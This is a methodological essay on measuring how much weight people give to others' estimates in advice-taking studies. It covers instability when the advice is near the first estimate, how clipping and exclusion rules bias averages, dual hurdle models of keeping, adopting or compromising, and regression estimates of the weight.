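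*The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) finds the same 1/x² tail when one normal variable is divided by another, whatever their means and variances. It also cites earlier work showing that the ratio can look close to normal, depending on how variable the denominator is. If the distances in a study average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, hardly any will come near zero, so the heavy tail will almost never show up in the data, even though it still exists in theory.

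Studies with real peers usually include some short distances between a person's estimate and the peer's. If a person and a randomly chosen peer are drawn from the same crowd, the difference between their estimates is as likely to be positive as negative, and its density is highest at zero.

The weight is much more stable when people type whole numbers and see a whole number. The shortest distance above zero is then 1, so noise of 5 units can shift the weight by at most 5, and the average weight settles towards a stable value as data accumulate. Even so, if distances are whole numbers from 1 to 50 in either direction, all equally common, distances of 1 and 2 make up 4% of the trials and produce 77% of the variance in the error. When the group figure is an average of several estimates, it need not be a whole number, and this protection largely disappears.

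### How extreme real weights get

The French experiment in the 2017 paper by Jayles and colleagues produced 5,394 pairs of estimates, with log weights from −30 to 200.

A modest revision can produce a huge weight when the group figure is close to the first estimate. Someone who estimates 1,000, sees 1,001 and changes the answer to 1,221 has a log weight of 200. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, work through a similar case with a weight of 100 and call such values "meaningless", because they result from how the weight is defined, not from a massive change of mind. Limiting the analysis to weights between about −1 and 2 excluded 5.3% of their data.

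A single weight of 200 adds only 0.04 to an average over 5,394 trials, but it can greatly distort one person's average. Each participant in the French experiment answered 29 questions, so someone with 28 weights averaging 0.34 and one of 200 would have a personal average of 7.2.

This matters for how Jayles and colleagues sorted people into types in 2017. They called the quarter of participants with the smallest average |S| over the first 24 questions "confident". Someone who kept their own answer 23 times and scored −30 once would have an average |S| of 1.25, which would probably be too high to count as confident.

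Jayles and colleagues also argue that weights below 0 and above 1 deserve more attention as real responses, which they call "contradicting" and "overreacting". They object to earlier studies that dismissed these weights as noise. They have a point, since people can have good reasons to move past the group. But the noise formula predicts many such weights even if nobody contradicts or overreacts, and predicts that they will bunch at short distances. A weight above 1 is therefore much better evidence of a real response when the group figure is ten times one's own estimate than when it is 1% higher.

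### Ordinary weights that are mostly noise

Extreme weights at least draw attention to themselves. Many other weights from close trials look perfectly normal and contain almost no information.

For the same person, with a real weight of 0.3 and normally distributed noise of 5 units, about 65% of the computed weights fall between 0 and 1 at a distance of 10. One trial might give 0.1 and the next 0.8. Rules that clip or exclude extreme weights would leave both values unchanged, and a reader would naturally conclude that the person ignored one peer and trusted the other.

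If real weights vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.2, these differences account for 80% of the variance in the computed weights at a distance of 50, but only 14% at a distance of 10. In both cases, the rest of the variance is noise.

The problem gets worse as people come to agree, as they may in the later rounds of a Delphi survey. A member who says 62%, sees a panel average of 60% and moves to 65% gets a weight of −1.5. They may distrust the panel, but they are at least as likely to have read something in the news. A researcher who compared early and late rounds could easily mistake the extra noise for a change in how people respond to each other's forecasts.

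Researchers have long known about these problems and still warn of them. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) write that such formulas "pose several measurement problems" and propose regression instead. Rosbach and colleagues mention the division by zero in their 2026 study of pathologists. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, from September 2026, cautions that the ratio "can be unstable when advice is close to the initial forecast".

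In that last study, though, the instability made almost no difference to the average weights. When the researchers recomputed them using only trials with a distance of at least 1, 5 or 10 units, no average changed by more than 0.02. They had fixed the recommendations in advance, and the participants' first forecasts in those rounds missed the true outcome by about 69 units on average. Only 3 of the 414 rounds with a single source of advice had a distance of less than 5 units on the 0-to-1,000 scale.

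## Clipping and exclusion rules, and what each does to the average

One weight of 200 can distort a participant's average, so most researchers clip or exclude extreme weights before averaging. Clipping replaces a weight beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, so with limits of 0 and 1, a weight of 6 becomes 1. Excluding a weight means dropping that trial from the average.

Papers also call clipping "truncating" or "winsorizing". Strictly, winsorizing sets the limits by percentile. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) defines it as raising values below, say, the 1st percentile to that percentile, and lowering values above the 99th to the 99th. Advice researchers often use the word for fixed limits instead, and the two kinds of limit can differ a lot. In the earlier example with distances spread evenly from −50 to 50 and noise of 5 units, 1% of weights are more than 5 above the real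 weight, so winsorizing at the 1st and 99th percentiles would leave weights of about 5 in the data.

### The rules in use

The most familiar rule clips at 0 and 1. Schultze and colleagues use it because earlier studies did, and because values outside that range occur in under 5% of cases, a figure they take from earlier studies rather than their own data. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, clip at the same limits. They asked people how much to save each month to reach a goal, showed them the average answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and let them revise. They registered the rule before running the study, so they could not have chosen it for its effect on the result.

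Häusser and colleagues clip only weights above 1, which changed 236 of their 2,880 weights, or 8%. Because their formula uses absolute values, some of the 236 may come from large moves away from the advice. After clipping, these moves get a weight of 1, the same as full adoption.

Other researchers exclude weights outside 0 to 1 because, they argue, the weight is well defined only when the second estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* dropped the 3% of its 792 trials that did not meet this condition. Yaniv states the same condition and reports that over 95% of cases met it. He then sorts all 450 trials into low, medium and high weights between 0 and 1, with shares that add up to 100%, but does not say how he handled the cases that failed the condition.

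Some rules have wider limits. Jayles and colleagues keep weights from −1 to 2 and drop the rest, about 5.3% of the data, because a few huge values would otherwise dominate the average. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) clip weights at −5 and 5. Their participants used a slider to show how confident they were in an answer, such as which period a painting came from, and the wide limits allow for people who end up more confident than the advice.

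*Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* applies three rules in order. The researchers first removed trials with no distance between the initial estimate and the advice. They then excluded weights below −1.3 or above 1.3, because such values wrongly suggest that the advice had a great influence. This removed 0.6% of the age trials and 1.4% of the trustworthiness trials. Finally, they clipped any remaining weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, which changed less than 0.1% of trials, or about three age trials and three trustworthiness trials.

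A minimum-distance rule excludes cases where the group figure was too close to the personal estimate, whatever the weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* requires a distance of at least 5 units on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and then clips the remaining weights to 0–1. Researchers can also keep every weight unchanged and report the median, as Jayles, Kim and colleagues did for their French experiment in 2017.

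### Ten trials under each rule

Suppose someone answers ten questions. On eight of them the group figure is 20 units from the person's first estimate, and the weights are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. On the ninth the group figure is 2 units away and the person moves 1 unit in the opposite direction, for a weight of −0.5. On the tenth it is 1 unit away and the person moves 6 units towards it, overshooting by 5, for a weight of 6.

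The last column of the table shows the results if the person had moved 6 units in the opposite direction on the tenth question, giving a weight of −6.

| Rule | Average | Average if the last weight is −6 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.79 | −0.41 |
| Clip at −5 and 5 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| Clip to −1–2 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Absolute weights, clipped above 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clip to 0–1 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Exclude outside 0–1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
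| Minimum distance of 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Median instead of mean | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Exclude outside −1–2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The raw mean is 0.79, although seven of the ten weights are 0.4 or lower. The tenth trial alone contributes 0.6 of that 0.79. Clipping the weights at −5 and 5 barely lowers the mean in a set this small.

Excluding weights outside −1 to 2 gives the lowest average, 0.21, because it removes the 6 from one close trial but keeps the −0.5 from the other, even though a distance of 2 is hardly more informative than a distance of 1. Clipping to the same limits gives 0.39, because the 6 stays in the data as a 2. The phrase "we limited weights to between −1 and 2" could describe either method.

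The order of clipping and averaging also matters. Clipping this person's average instead of the individual weights would change nothing, since 0.79 is already between 0 and 1. A cutoff of three standard deviations would also change nothing, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, and no value in a set of ten can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. The cutoff can only affect larger sets, such as the thousands of trials in the face study.

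The median is less sensitive to the size of an extreme weight, but it still depends on the weight's direction. Moving the 6 to the other end of the list lowers the median from 0.25 to 0.10. The median also discards information that researchers usually want. If a person keeps their estimate on six trials out of ten and adopts the group figure on the other four, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4. The median correctly describes the typical trial but badly understates the group's overall influence.

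### What happens when moves away from the group become zeros

Clipping negative weights to 0 treats a person who moved away from the group as if they had kept their original estimate. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that this keeps the average weight from being negative and biases results towards finding that people take advice. If someone moves 30% of the way towards the group on one question and 30% away from it on the next, the two weights average 0 before clipping and 0.15 after.

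The bias arises even if nobody reacts against the group. If a person ignores the group, but their second estimates vary around their first with a standard deviation of 5 units, their weights should average 0. With normally distributed noise, clipping to 0–1 raises that average to 0.04 when the group figure is 50 units away, 0.10 when it is 20 away and 0.20 when it is 10 away. Taking absolute weights and capping them at 1 doubles these averages, to 0.08, 0.20 and 0.39, because it counts moves away from the group as moves towards it.

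Clipping negative weights to zero means that the average cannot be negative, so it would almost always pass a test of whether it is greater than zero, even if people ignored the advice, as long as they sometimes changed their answers. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 averages from earlier studies and report that the overall weight is significantly above zero. That weight is large enough that hardly anyone would doubt that people use advice, but the significance test adds little evidence. A better comparison would be with trials where people revise without seeing anyone else's answer. The researcher could pair those answers with a group figure that the participants never saw and apply the same clipping rule.

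Clipping at 1 lowers the average by reducing the weights of people who went past the group figure. The net effect of clipping at both 0 and 1 depends on the data. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, it reduced the average weight on a human expert's recommendation from 0.44 to 0.42, so overshoots must have affected the average more than moves away from the advice did. But when noise is the main cause of extreme weights and the real weight is below 0.5, clipping raises the average, because more of the noise falls below 0 than above 1.

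### The pull towards the middle of the limits

When the group figure is very close to the person's first estimate, the computed weight is mostly noise. About half of the weights fall far below 0 and about half far above 1. Clipping turns these into roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones, so they average about 0.5 however much weight the person really gave the group figure. Excluding weights outside 0–1 also gives an average of about 0.5, because the few that remain are spread almost evenly across that range.

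The next table shows the expected average for a person whose real weight is always 0.3, with normally distributed noise of 5 units.

| Distance | Clip to 0–1 | Exclude outside 0–1 | Clip to −1–2 | Exclude outside −1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
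| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Exclusion distorts the average more than clipping does at every distance where the two differ. In a study with mixed distances, this extra distortion is partly offset because exclusion removes most of the closest trials. With limits of 0 and 1, it keeps about 65% of trials at a distance of 10 but only 8% at a distance of 1. Wider limits distort the average less but leave more noise in it.

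The pull is always towards the middle of the range, which is 0.5 for both pairs of limits in the table but 0 for limits of −1.3 and 1.3 or −5 and 5. Two studies with identical participants and many short distances could therefore report different averages, one too high and one too low, only because their limits differ.

Clipping can also distort comparisons within a single study. Suppose people give an expert and a novice the same weight, 0.3, but the expert's answers are typically 10 units from their own and the novice's 50. After clipping to 0–1, the average weight appears to be 0.37 for the expert and 0.30 for the novice. Clipping produces the whole difference, and collecting more data would make it look more certain, so a researcher could easily report that people trust experts more or that they give more weight to nearby opinions.

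Clipped data also look much cleaner than they are, because these rules get rid of the obviously absurd values but leave unchanged the noisy weights that happen to fall within the limits.

### Choosing trials by distance

Excluding trials by weight selects them according to how the person responded, which is what the study is trying to measure. Requiring a minimum distance between the first estimate and the advice avoids much of this problem, because that distance is fixed before the person gives a second estimate. If the noise in the second estimate does not depend on the distance, dropping close trials removes as many errors in one direction as in the other.

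Keeping only the trials in which people moved has the same flaw. Vodrahalli and colleagues count a participant as having responded to the advice only if the slider moved by at least the width of its knob, 3.5% of the scale, and they plot weights only for those responses. This suits their question of whether people who use advice treat human and AI sources alike, but an average calculated that way would not measure how much people use advice in general. In the ten-trial example, clipping to 0–1 and leaving out the three trials with no movement would raise the average from 0.34 to 0.49.

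A minimum distance removes the trials where people nearly agreed with their peers, so the average describes only cases of real disagreement. People may respond differently when they nearly agree. This limitation seems acceptable, because the close trials contain almost no information about the weight, but the paper should mention it.

The threshold also needs a justification. Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate a treatment effect by dividing by a quantity that is close to zero for some patients. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) warns that after researchers drop or cap such cases, the result is often highly sensitive to the cutoff, which they tend to choose ad hoc. With the weight of advice, researchers can calculate the cutoff if they know roughly how noisy the second estimates are. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 units and they will tolerate a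 standard deviation of 0.25 in the weight, the minimum distance between the first estimate and the advice should be 5/0.25 = 20 units.

### Few trials affected, or real behaviour lost?

The usual defence of clipping is that it changes the average very little. Bailey and colleagues describe the bias from zeroing but say it is generally not a substantial problem, because most second estimates lie between the first estimate and the advice. They are often right. If 3% of trials have negative weights averaging −0.5, setting them to 0 raises the overall average by 0.015, which hardly matters when the average is around 0.3.

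Many trials can fall outside the limits. In the slider experiment by Love and colleagues, 26% did, and weights above 1 were about twice as common in one phase as in another. A rule that changes twice as many trials in one condition as in another can distort the comparison between them, even if it has little effect on the overall average. A low share of trials outside the limits doesn't show that the other weights are reliable, because noisy weights can also fall inside the limits.

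The main objection to clipping is that some people really do move past the group figure or away from it, and the rules erase this behaviour from the data. *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) makes the general point that capping extreme values reduces an estimate's variance but introduces bias by changing the quantity the researcher is estimating. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* gives the example of capping the incomes of the richest households, which changes the population that the figures describe.

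Going past the advice can be the correct response. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a painting is Baroque rather than Romantic, and an advisor is 70% sure. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence and the two periods were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds are 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, a probability of about 78%. The person should end up more confident than the advisor, with a weight of 18/10, or 1.8. Clipping would record this weight as 1, the same as adopting the advisor's estimate, and exclusion would drop it.

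The distance between the first estimate and the advice is the best guide to whether a weight outside 0–1 is a real response or noise. With noise of 5 units, a weight of 1.5 is almost certainly a real response at a distance of 50, but at a distance of 2 it is not evidence of one. A weight of 0.5 at a distance of 2 is no better as evidence, though every rule based on the weight would keep it. Dropping the close trials and leaving the others unclipped therefore seems better than clipping everything to 0–1. Typing errors can still produce absurd weights at any distance, so researchers should look for them in the estimates themselves.

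### What a study should report

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* is a good model for reporting the effect of these rules. Alongside its main figures, it gives the average weight for each of three sources of advice under four minimum distances (anything above zero, 1, 5 and 10 units), with and without clipping to 0–1. The choice of rule makes almost no difference in these data. The averages for the human expert vary the most, and they only range from 0.42 to 0.45. The same table would be even more useful in a study with many short distances, where the averages might well differ more.

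A paper should also state whether it used the signed or the absolute formula, whether it clipped individual weights or each person's average, and how many trials it changed or dropped beyond each limit in each condition. "We winsorized the weights" omits nearly all of this information. Registering the rule in advance, as Niszczota and Abbas did, stops researchers from trying several rules and keeping the most convenient, but it does not reduce any bias in the rule itself.

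Bailey and colleagues pooled papers that used the standard formula or a variant of it, so their average mixes weights from different formulas and probably from different clipping rules. Anyone combining studies needs the individual trials to convert an average from one rule to another. The simplest remedy is to publish the personal estimate, the group figure and the second estimate for every trial, including those that the analysis left out.

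## Keep, compromise or adopt: what the average conceals

Even when the weights in a study are free of noise, an average of 0.3 can come from different ways of revising. People might move about 30% of the way towards their peers each time. But as Love and colleagues point out, someone who keeps their own answer on 70% of trials and adopts the other one on 30% also averages 0.3, without ever moving 30% of the way. So does someone who keeps their answer on 40% of trials and moves exactly halfway on the rest.

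These patterns can affect accuracy very differently. Suppose a person's estimates and a peer's both have a typical error of 10 units (the square root of the average squared error). Suppose their errors are independent, their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and the person cannot tell on which trials the peer is closer to the truth.

| Pattern | Mean weight | Median weight | Typical error of the second estimate |
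|---|---|---|---|
| Move 30% of the way every time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Keep on 40% of trials, move halfway on 60% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Keep on 70% of trials, adopt on 30% | 0.3 | 0 | 10 |

Combining two estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. The person in the last row picks one estimate instead of combining them, so they do no better than if they had never seen the peer's answer.

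### Three peaks

*Strategies for revising judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) showed that people do mix these strategies. One task was to estimate the average salaries of business school graduates. A histogram of the weights had peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. Across four experiments, people chose one of the two numbers in close to half of cases and took the plain average in about a fifth. They mixed the numbers unequally in the remaining 30% or so, which is the only response that an average weight of 0.3 seems to describe.

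Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, found the same three peaks in Germany and China. They asked 149 German and 142 Chinese students to estimate the yearly rainfall in 12 regions from three or six imperfect measurements. A simulated colleague then gave advice based on other measurements of the same quality. The students knew how many measurements each estimate was based on, and over the whole experiment they and the colleague had equally good information.

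The German students gave the advice an average weight of 0.37 and the Chinese students 0.44, but their responses differed more than these averages show. The German students most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese students most often averaged it with their own estimate.

An earlier comparison by Mercier and colleagues also found a higher weight in the East Asian sample, but in this case it was because the Japanese students adopted the advice completely more often than the French students did. Schultze and Chen suspect that this had little to do with culture, because some questions were about things like the year Marilyn Monroe died, and the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate. People who know little about a question have good reason to copy someone else's answer. We could not tell from the average weight alone that the two comparisons might need different explanations.

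The three peaks appear even when people can judge how good the advice is. In an earlier experiment with 83 German students, the peaks at 0 and 1 remained when the student and the adviser had the same number of measurements, even though the best response was then a weight of 0.5 and the students had enough information to work that out.

People do know how to average, though. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) compared people revising their own estimate with people combining the estimates of others. Given identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments, participants often ignored the advice when revising but averaged when combining. So people who give advice a weight of 0 probably do so more because the original estimate is their own than because they don't see the point of averaging.

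### Five responses to hard questions

The 2017 experiment by Jayles and colleagues shows the whole distribution most clearly, including the weights that other researchers clip or exclude. In France, 186 people each answered 29 hard questions, giving 5,394 pairs of first and second estimates.

People answered one after another and did not know how many earlier answers the group figure summarised. For every 20 real participants, the researchers secretly added 0, 5, 15 or 80 virtual experts, so experts supplied between 0% and 80% of the answers. The experts always gave the true value. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and picked the reason for their second estimate from a list of eight.

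The log weights had a median of 0.34. Most formed a broad hump, with sharp peaks at exactly 0 and exactly 1. Jayles and colleagues sorted them into five types of response. CNRS, the French research agency behind the study, reports the share of each type in its announcement, *Modeling social interactions to improve collective decision-making*.

| Response | Weight | Share in France |
|---|---|---|
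| Contradict | below 0 | 2% |
| Keep | 0 | 29% |
| Compromise | between 0 and 1 | 59% |
| Adopt | 1 | 4% |
| Overreact | above 1 | 6% |

The median of 0.34 understates the typical compromise. Contradictions and kept answers make up 31% of the weights, so only another 19% can lie between 0 and 0.34. The remaining compromises, 40% of all weights, must lie above 0.34, so in about two-thirds of compromises people moved more than 0.34 of the way towards their peers.

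The shares are percentages of responses, although CNRS describes them as percentages of people. A participant could keep their answer to one question, compromise on the next and overreact to a third.

People were still fairly consistent. Jayles and colleagues compared their "confident" quarter of participants with the "followers", the quarter whose weights on the first 24 questions were closest to 1. On the last five questions, the peak at 0 was about seven times as high as the peak at 1 among the confident participants, but less than twice as high among the followers. This is good evidence of lasting differences, though the numbers are a little puzzling. The overall shares of 29% and 4% also give a ratio of about seven, which should be lower than the ratio for the confident participants. Either the last five questions were unusual or the peaks include some weights only close to 0 or 1.

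An early version of the paper called the five responses "personality traits", and the published version calls them "behavioral traits". The change seems right, because consistent differences in how people respond may come from what they know as well as from their personality. Participants who kept their answers had made the most accurate first estimates, and those who adopted the group figure or overreacted to it had made the least accurate ones. Confident participants were also generally more accurate. A weight of 0 can therefore mean that someone knows the answer or that they are stubborn.

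People who overreacted, by going past the group figure, often had a reason too. According to CNRS, they thought the rest of the group had, like them, guessed too low. Those who contradicted the group figure mostly could not justify their decision, and theirs was the only response followed by a drop in accuracy. This fits the view that many contradictions are noise, while at least some overreactions are deliberate.

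Exact adoption may be rare partly because people round the numbers they type. Someone who starts at 1,000, sees 1,873 and decides to go along with the group might well enter 1,900, which gives a log weight of 1.02 and counts as overreacting. If they enter 1,850, they count as compromising. Rounding rarely affects people who keep their answer, because their own number is usually already round.

The results from 180 people in Japan were very similar. Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues later found the same five responses among another 180 people, who answered 32 questions each (*The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, 2020). This time most of the hidden virtual participants gave wrong answers, some far too high or too low. A large share of people still moved only part of the way towards the group figure, which limited the harm when that figure was badly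 wrong.

### The dual hurdle model

A histogram shows that people respond in different ways, but not why they choose one response over another. Himmelstein (2022) built a statistical model of that choice in *Decline, adopt or compromise?* Statisticians use the term "hurdle" when many observations share a single value, such as zero, and the rest vary continuously. The model has two hurdles because many weights are exactly 0 and many are exactly 1.

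Himmelstein and Budescu describe advice taking as a two-stage process. The person first decides whether to keep their answer, adopt the advice or compromise. If they compromise, they then decide how far to move. Their model estimates the two decisions separately.

Let z be a list of facts about the trial that might matter, such as whether the advisor is an expert. The model multiplies each fact by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a score. One set of coefficients, b1, gives a score for keeping, and another set, b2, gives a score for adopting. Compromising is the baseline and always has a score of 0. The probabilities follow from a multinomial logistic regression, the standard method for a choice among three or more options:

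P(keep) = exp(b1·z) / [1 + exp(b1·z) + exp(b2·z)]

P(adopt) = exp(b2·z) / [1 + exp(b1·z) + exp(b2·z)]

P(compromise) = 1 − P(keep) − P(adopt)

Suppose keeping is half as likely as compromising, and adopting is a tenth as likely as compromising. The exponentials of their scores are then 0.5 and 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, and the probabilities are 31% for keeping, 6% for adopting and 63% for compromising.

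For the trials with a compromise, the model draws the weight from a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1:

w ~ Beta(φμ, φ(1 − μ))

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−b3·z))

φ = exp(b4·z)

Here μ is the average weight among compromises, and φ controls how tightly the weights cluster around it. The formula for μ keeps it between 0 and 1 whatever the score, and the formula for φ keeps it positive. If μ is 0.4 and φ is 5, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2. Raising φ to 50 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07.

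The familiar average weight can be recovered from these parts:

average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise)·μ

In the example, the average weight is 0.0625 + 0.625 × 0.4, or 0.31. Now suppose that calling the advisor an expert raises the average to 0.35. The label might double the odds of adopting rather than compromising, while compromises stay the same size. Or people might adopt as often as before, while the average compromise grows from 0.40 to 0.46. The hurdle model can distinguish these explanations, unlike a comparison of average weights.

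### What changed in three earlier studies

Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to data from three earlier studies. The weights in all three followed the three-part distribution, and people differed substantially in how often they chose one number rather than averaging the two.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from a person. In the reanalysis, this came from how often people kept their estimate, adopted the advice or compromised, rather than from the size of the compromises. Both ordinary participants and experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's number outright than a person's. If a company worries that its staff rely too much on software, the problem would be people who copy the software's number, and advice about how to weigh that number might not change what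 they do.

The second reanalysis used the researchers' own forecasting data, which appear to be those from Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*. For forecasts about the more distant future, the hurdle model showed a preference for algorithms that the original analysis had missed, again in the initial choice. This result calls for some caution because it appeared only in a reanalysis, and because the model has four sets of coefficients where an ordinary regression has one, which makes a chance finding more likely.

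In the city-distance experiment by Schultze and colleagues, people gave less weight to advice very close to their own estimate, mainly because they more often kept their answer. Rounding could explain part of this, because it turns very small moves into none. But the general tendency to favour one's own estimate came from compromises that stayed too close to the person's first answer, rather than from the many weights of 0, the obvious alternative explanation for a low average.

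Himmelstein and Budescu call the initial choice "low effort" and the averaging "high effort". These labels are plausible, but the weights don't measure effort. Someone may think hard about a peer's answer before keeping their own, or split the difference without thinking. Response times would be better evidence. A good fit also doesn't prove that people decide in two steps, since a person could settle on a final number directly and produce the same distribution.

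### The 2026 meta-analysis

Helmer and colleagues fitted the dual hurdle model to their pooled data from 49 studies and presented the results in a 2026 conference talk. Compromising was the most common response overall, and complete adoption of advice was relatively rare. Both findings agree with the French experiment.

But the studies and the participants varied widely. In some studies, people kept their own answer more often than they compromised. The French shares are therefore not constants of human behaviour. Adoption in particular depends on the task. It was unusually common in Schultze and Chen's experiment with 83 students, where on some trials the participant had no measurements and the advisor had several, so copying the advisor was right.

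The meta-analysis clearly improves on pooling average weights because it distinguishes a study in which most responses were compromises from one with the same average in which most people kept their answers. Its results still depend on what counts as a compromise, an exact match and a missing value in each of the 49 studies.

### Where the model fits badly

The dual hurdle model cannot handle weights below 0 or above 1, so researchers have to clip or exclude them first. This can affect the model much more than an average. In the French data, clipping to 0–1 would turn the 6% of overreactions into adoptions and the 2% of contradictions into kept answers. The share of adoptions would rise from 4% to 10%, and more than half of them would come from people who had gone past the group figure. Excluding these responses would leave adoption at about 4% but would drop 8% of the data. Either choice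 would be hard to defend with the slider used by Love and colleagues, where 26% of weights fell outside the range.

The model also relies on a sharp distinction between a weight of exactly 1 and a weight of 0.97. *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses* (2024) objects to the same kind of distinction in a closely related model from Ospina and Ferrari (2010), when discussing an experiment on loss aversion. In that experiment, a score of 1 meant fully rational behaviour, and it seemed implausible that fully rational people had different motives from people who scored just under 1. The paper's preferred model instead extends the beta distribution slightly beyond 0 and 1, and records values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

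For advice, the objection seems right near a weight of 1 but wrong at 0. People who round the advice before typing it are following the same strategy as those who copy it exactly. Keeping an answer, however, looks like a separate act. If zeros were just very small movements, many weights would fall just above 0, but the histograms dip between 0 and 0.5.

People who split the difference exactly create a similar problem in the middle. A beta distribution can have only one hump between 0 and 1, so it cannot represent both the peak that Soll and Larrick found at 0.5 and a broad spread of other compromises. The two are lumped together as compromising.

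Rare responses also make the model hard to estimate. In the loss-aversion data, the Ospina–Ferrari approach needed 19 or 25 parameters where the alternative needed 12, and some of the estimates were infinite. Estimates become infinite when a predictor separates the responses perfectly, for instance if nobody in one condition ever adopts the advice. With an adoption rate of 4%, a condition with 50 independent trials has a 13% chance of containing no adoptions. Himmelstein and Budescu use Bayesian estimation, which can keep the estimates finite through prior assumptions, but in a condition with no adoptions the estimates depend mostly on those assumptions.

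Simpler versions avoid some of these difficulties. *First Impressions* (2026) measures how AI summaries and user reviews shift people's ratings. Between 23% and 60% of the ratings did not change, depending on the condition. The paper uses a logistic regression to model whether a rating changed, then an ordinary regression to model the size and direction of the change among those that did. Ratings that moved in the wrong direction stay in the data, but the method does not distinguish compromising from adopting.

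The simulation model in the 2017 paper by Jayles and colleagues preserves that distinction. Each simulated person keeps their answer with one probability, adopts the group figure with another, and otherwise draws a weight from a bell curve that extends below 0 and above 1. The bell curve is only a rough fit. One that matched the shares of contradictions and overreactions in France would be centred at about 0.58 and would imply an overall median of 0.43, higher than the observed 0.34.

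## Estimating the weight by regression

Researchers who only need an average weight can avoid both the unstable ratios and the clipping rules by not dividing trial by trial. They plot the change in each estimate, x2 − x1, against the distance, d, and fit a straight line through the origin:

x2 − x1 = w·d + e

The slope of the line is the weight of advice. If a person always moves 30% of the way towards the group figure, noise scatters the points around a line with a slope of 0.3. Noise of 5 units shifts a point by 5 units whether the group figure is 1 unit away or 50, so a close group figure no longer produces absurd values.

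### Why close trials hardly matter

The usual method, least squares, picks the slope that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

w = Σ d·(x2 − x1) / Σ d²

where both sums run over all trials. Now let wₜ be the ordinary weight on trial t. By definition, x2 − x1 = wₜ·d on that trial, and substituting this into the formula gives

w = Σ d²·wₜ / Σ d²

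So the slope is an average of the trial weights in which each trial counts in proportion to d². A trial at a distance of 20 counts 400 times as much as one at a distance of 1. The weight is undefined for trials with a distance of zero, but they can stay in the data because they add nothing to either sum.

In the ten-trial example from the discussion of clipping, Σ d² is 3,205 and Σ d²·wₜ is 964, so the slope is 0.30 without clipping. The slope would still be 0.30 if the extreme weight of 6 had been −6, because that trial makes up a tenth of the ordinary average but only 0.03% of the d²-weighted average.

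Counting trials by d² also gives the most precise average, because it counts each trial in inverse proportion to the variance of the error in its weight, which is σ²/d². This assumes that the real weight is the same on every trial and that the noise is equally large at every distance.

Under those assumptions the slope is not biased towards 0.5. For a person with a real weight of 0.3 and noise of 5 units, 30 trials at a distance of 10 give slopes that average 0.30, with a standard error of 0.09, while weights clipped to 0–1 average 0.37. At a distance of 1, 30 trials contain too little information for a useful estimate, but the researcher can see this from the standard error, which is 0.91.

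The slope and the average weight can differ even without noise. The person who moved 5 units out of 10 on one trial and 10 out of 100 on another had an average weight of 0.3 and covered 0.14 of the total distance. Their slope is 0.10, because the 100-unit trial counts a hundred times as much as the 10-unit trial.

### Adding an intercept

Many researchers also fit an intercept, so the line need not pass through the origin. The intercept captures changes that people make regardless of the group figure, such as a tendency to guess higher the second time. With an intercept, the d² identity no longer holds exactly. The distances also have to vary, because if the group figure is always 20 units above the first estimate, the regression can't separate the intercept from the slope.

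Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, used this kind of regression to reanalyse an experiment in which groups of 12 people answered six factual questions five times each. When people saw the mean of the group's guesses after each round, the change in their guesses increased linearly with their distance from the mean on all six questions. When they saw nothing, there was no clear relation. This comparison is useful because noise in the first estimate can produce a positive slope even without any social influence. The mean included the person's own guess, which makes each slope about 9% higher than it would be if the regression used the mean of the other members' guesses.

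A straight line can fit the pooled points even when people adjust differently. If half the people ignore the mean and the other half move 60% of the way to it, the points still scatter around a line with a slope of 0.3. The straight line therefore doesn't establish what Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude, that differences between people play no role in how they adjust.

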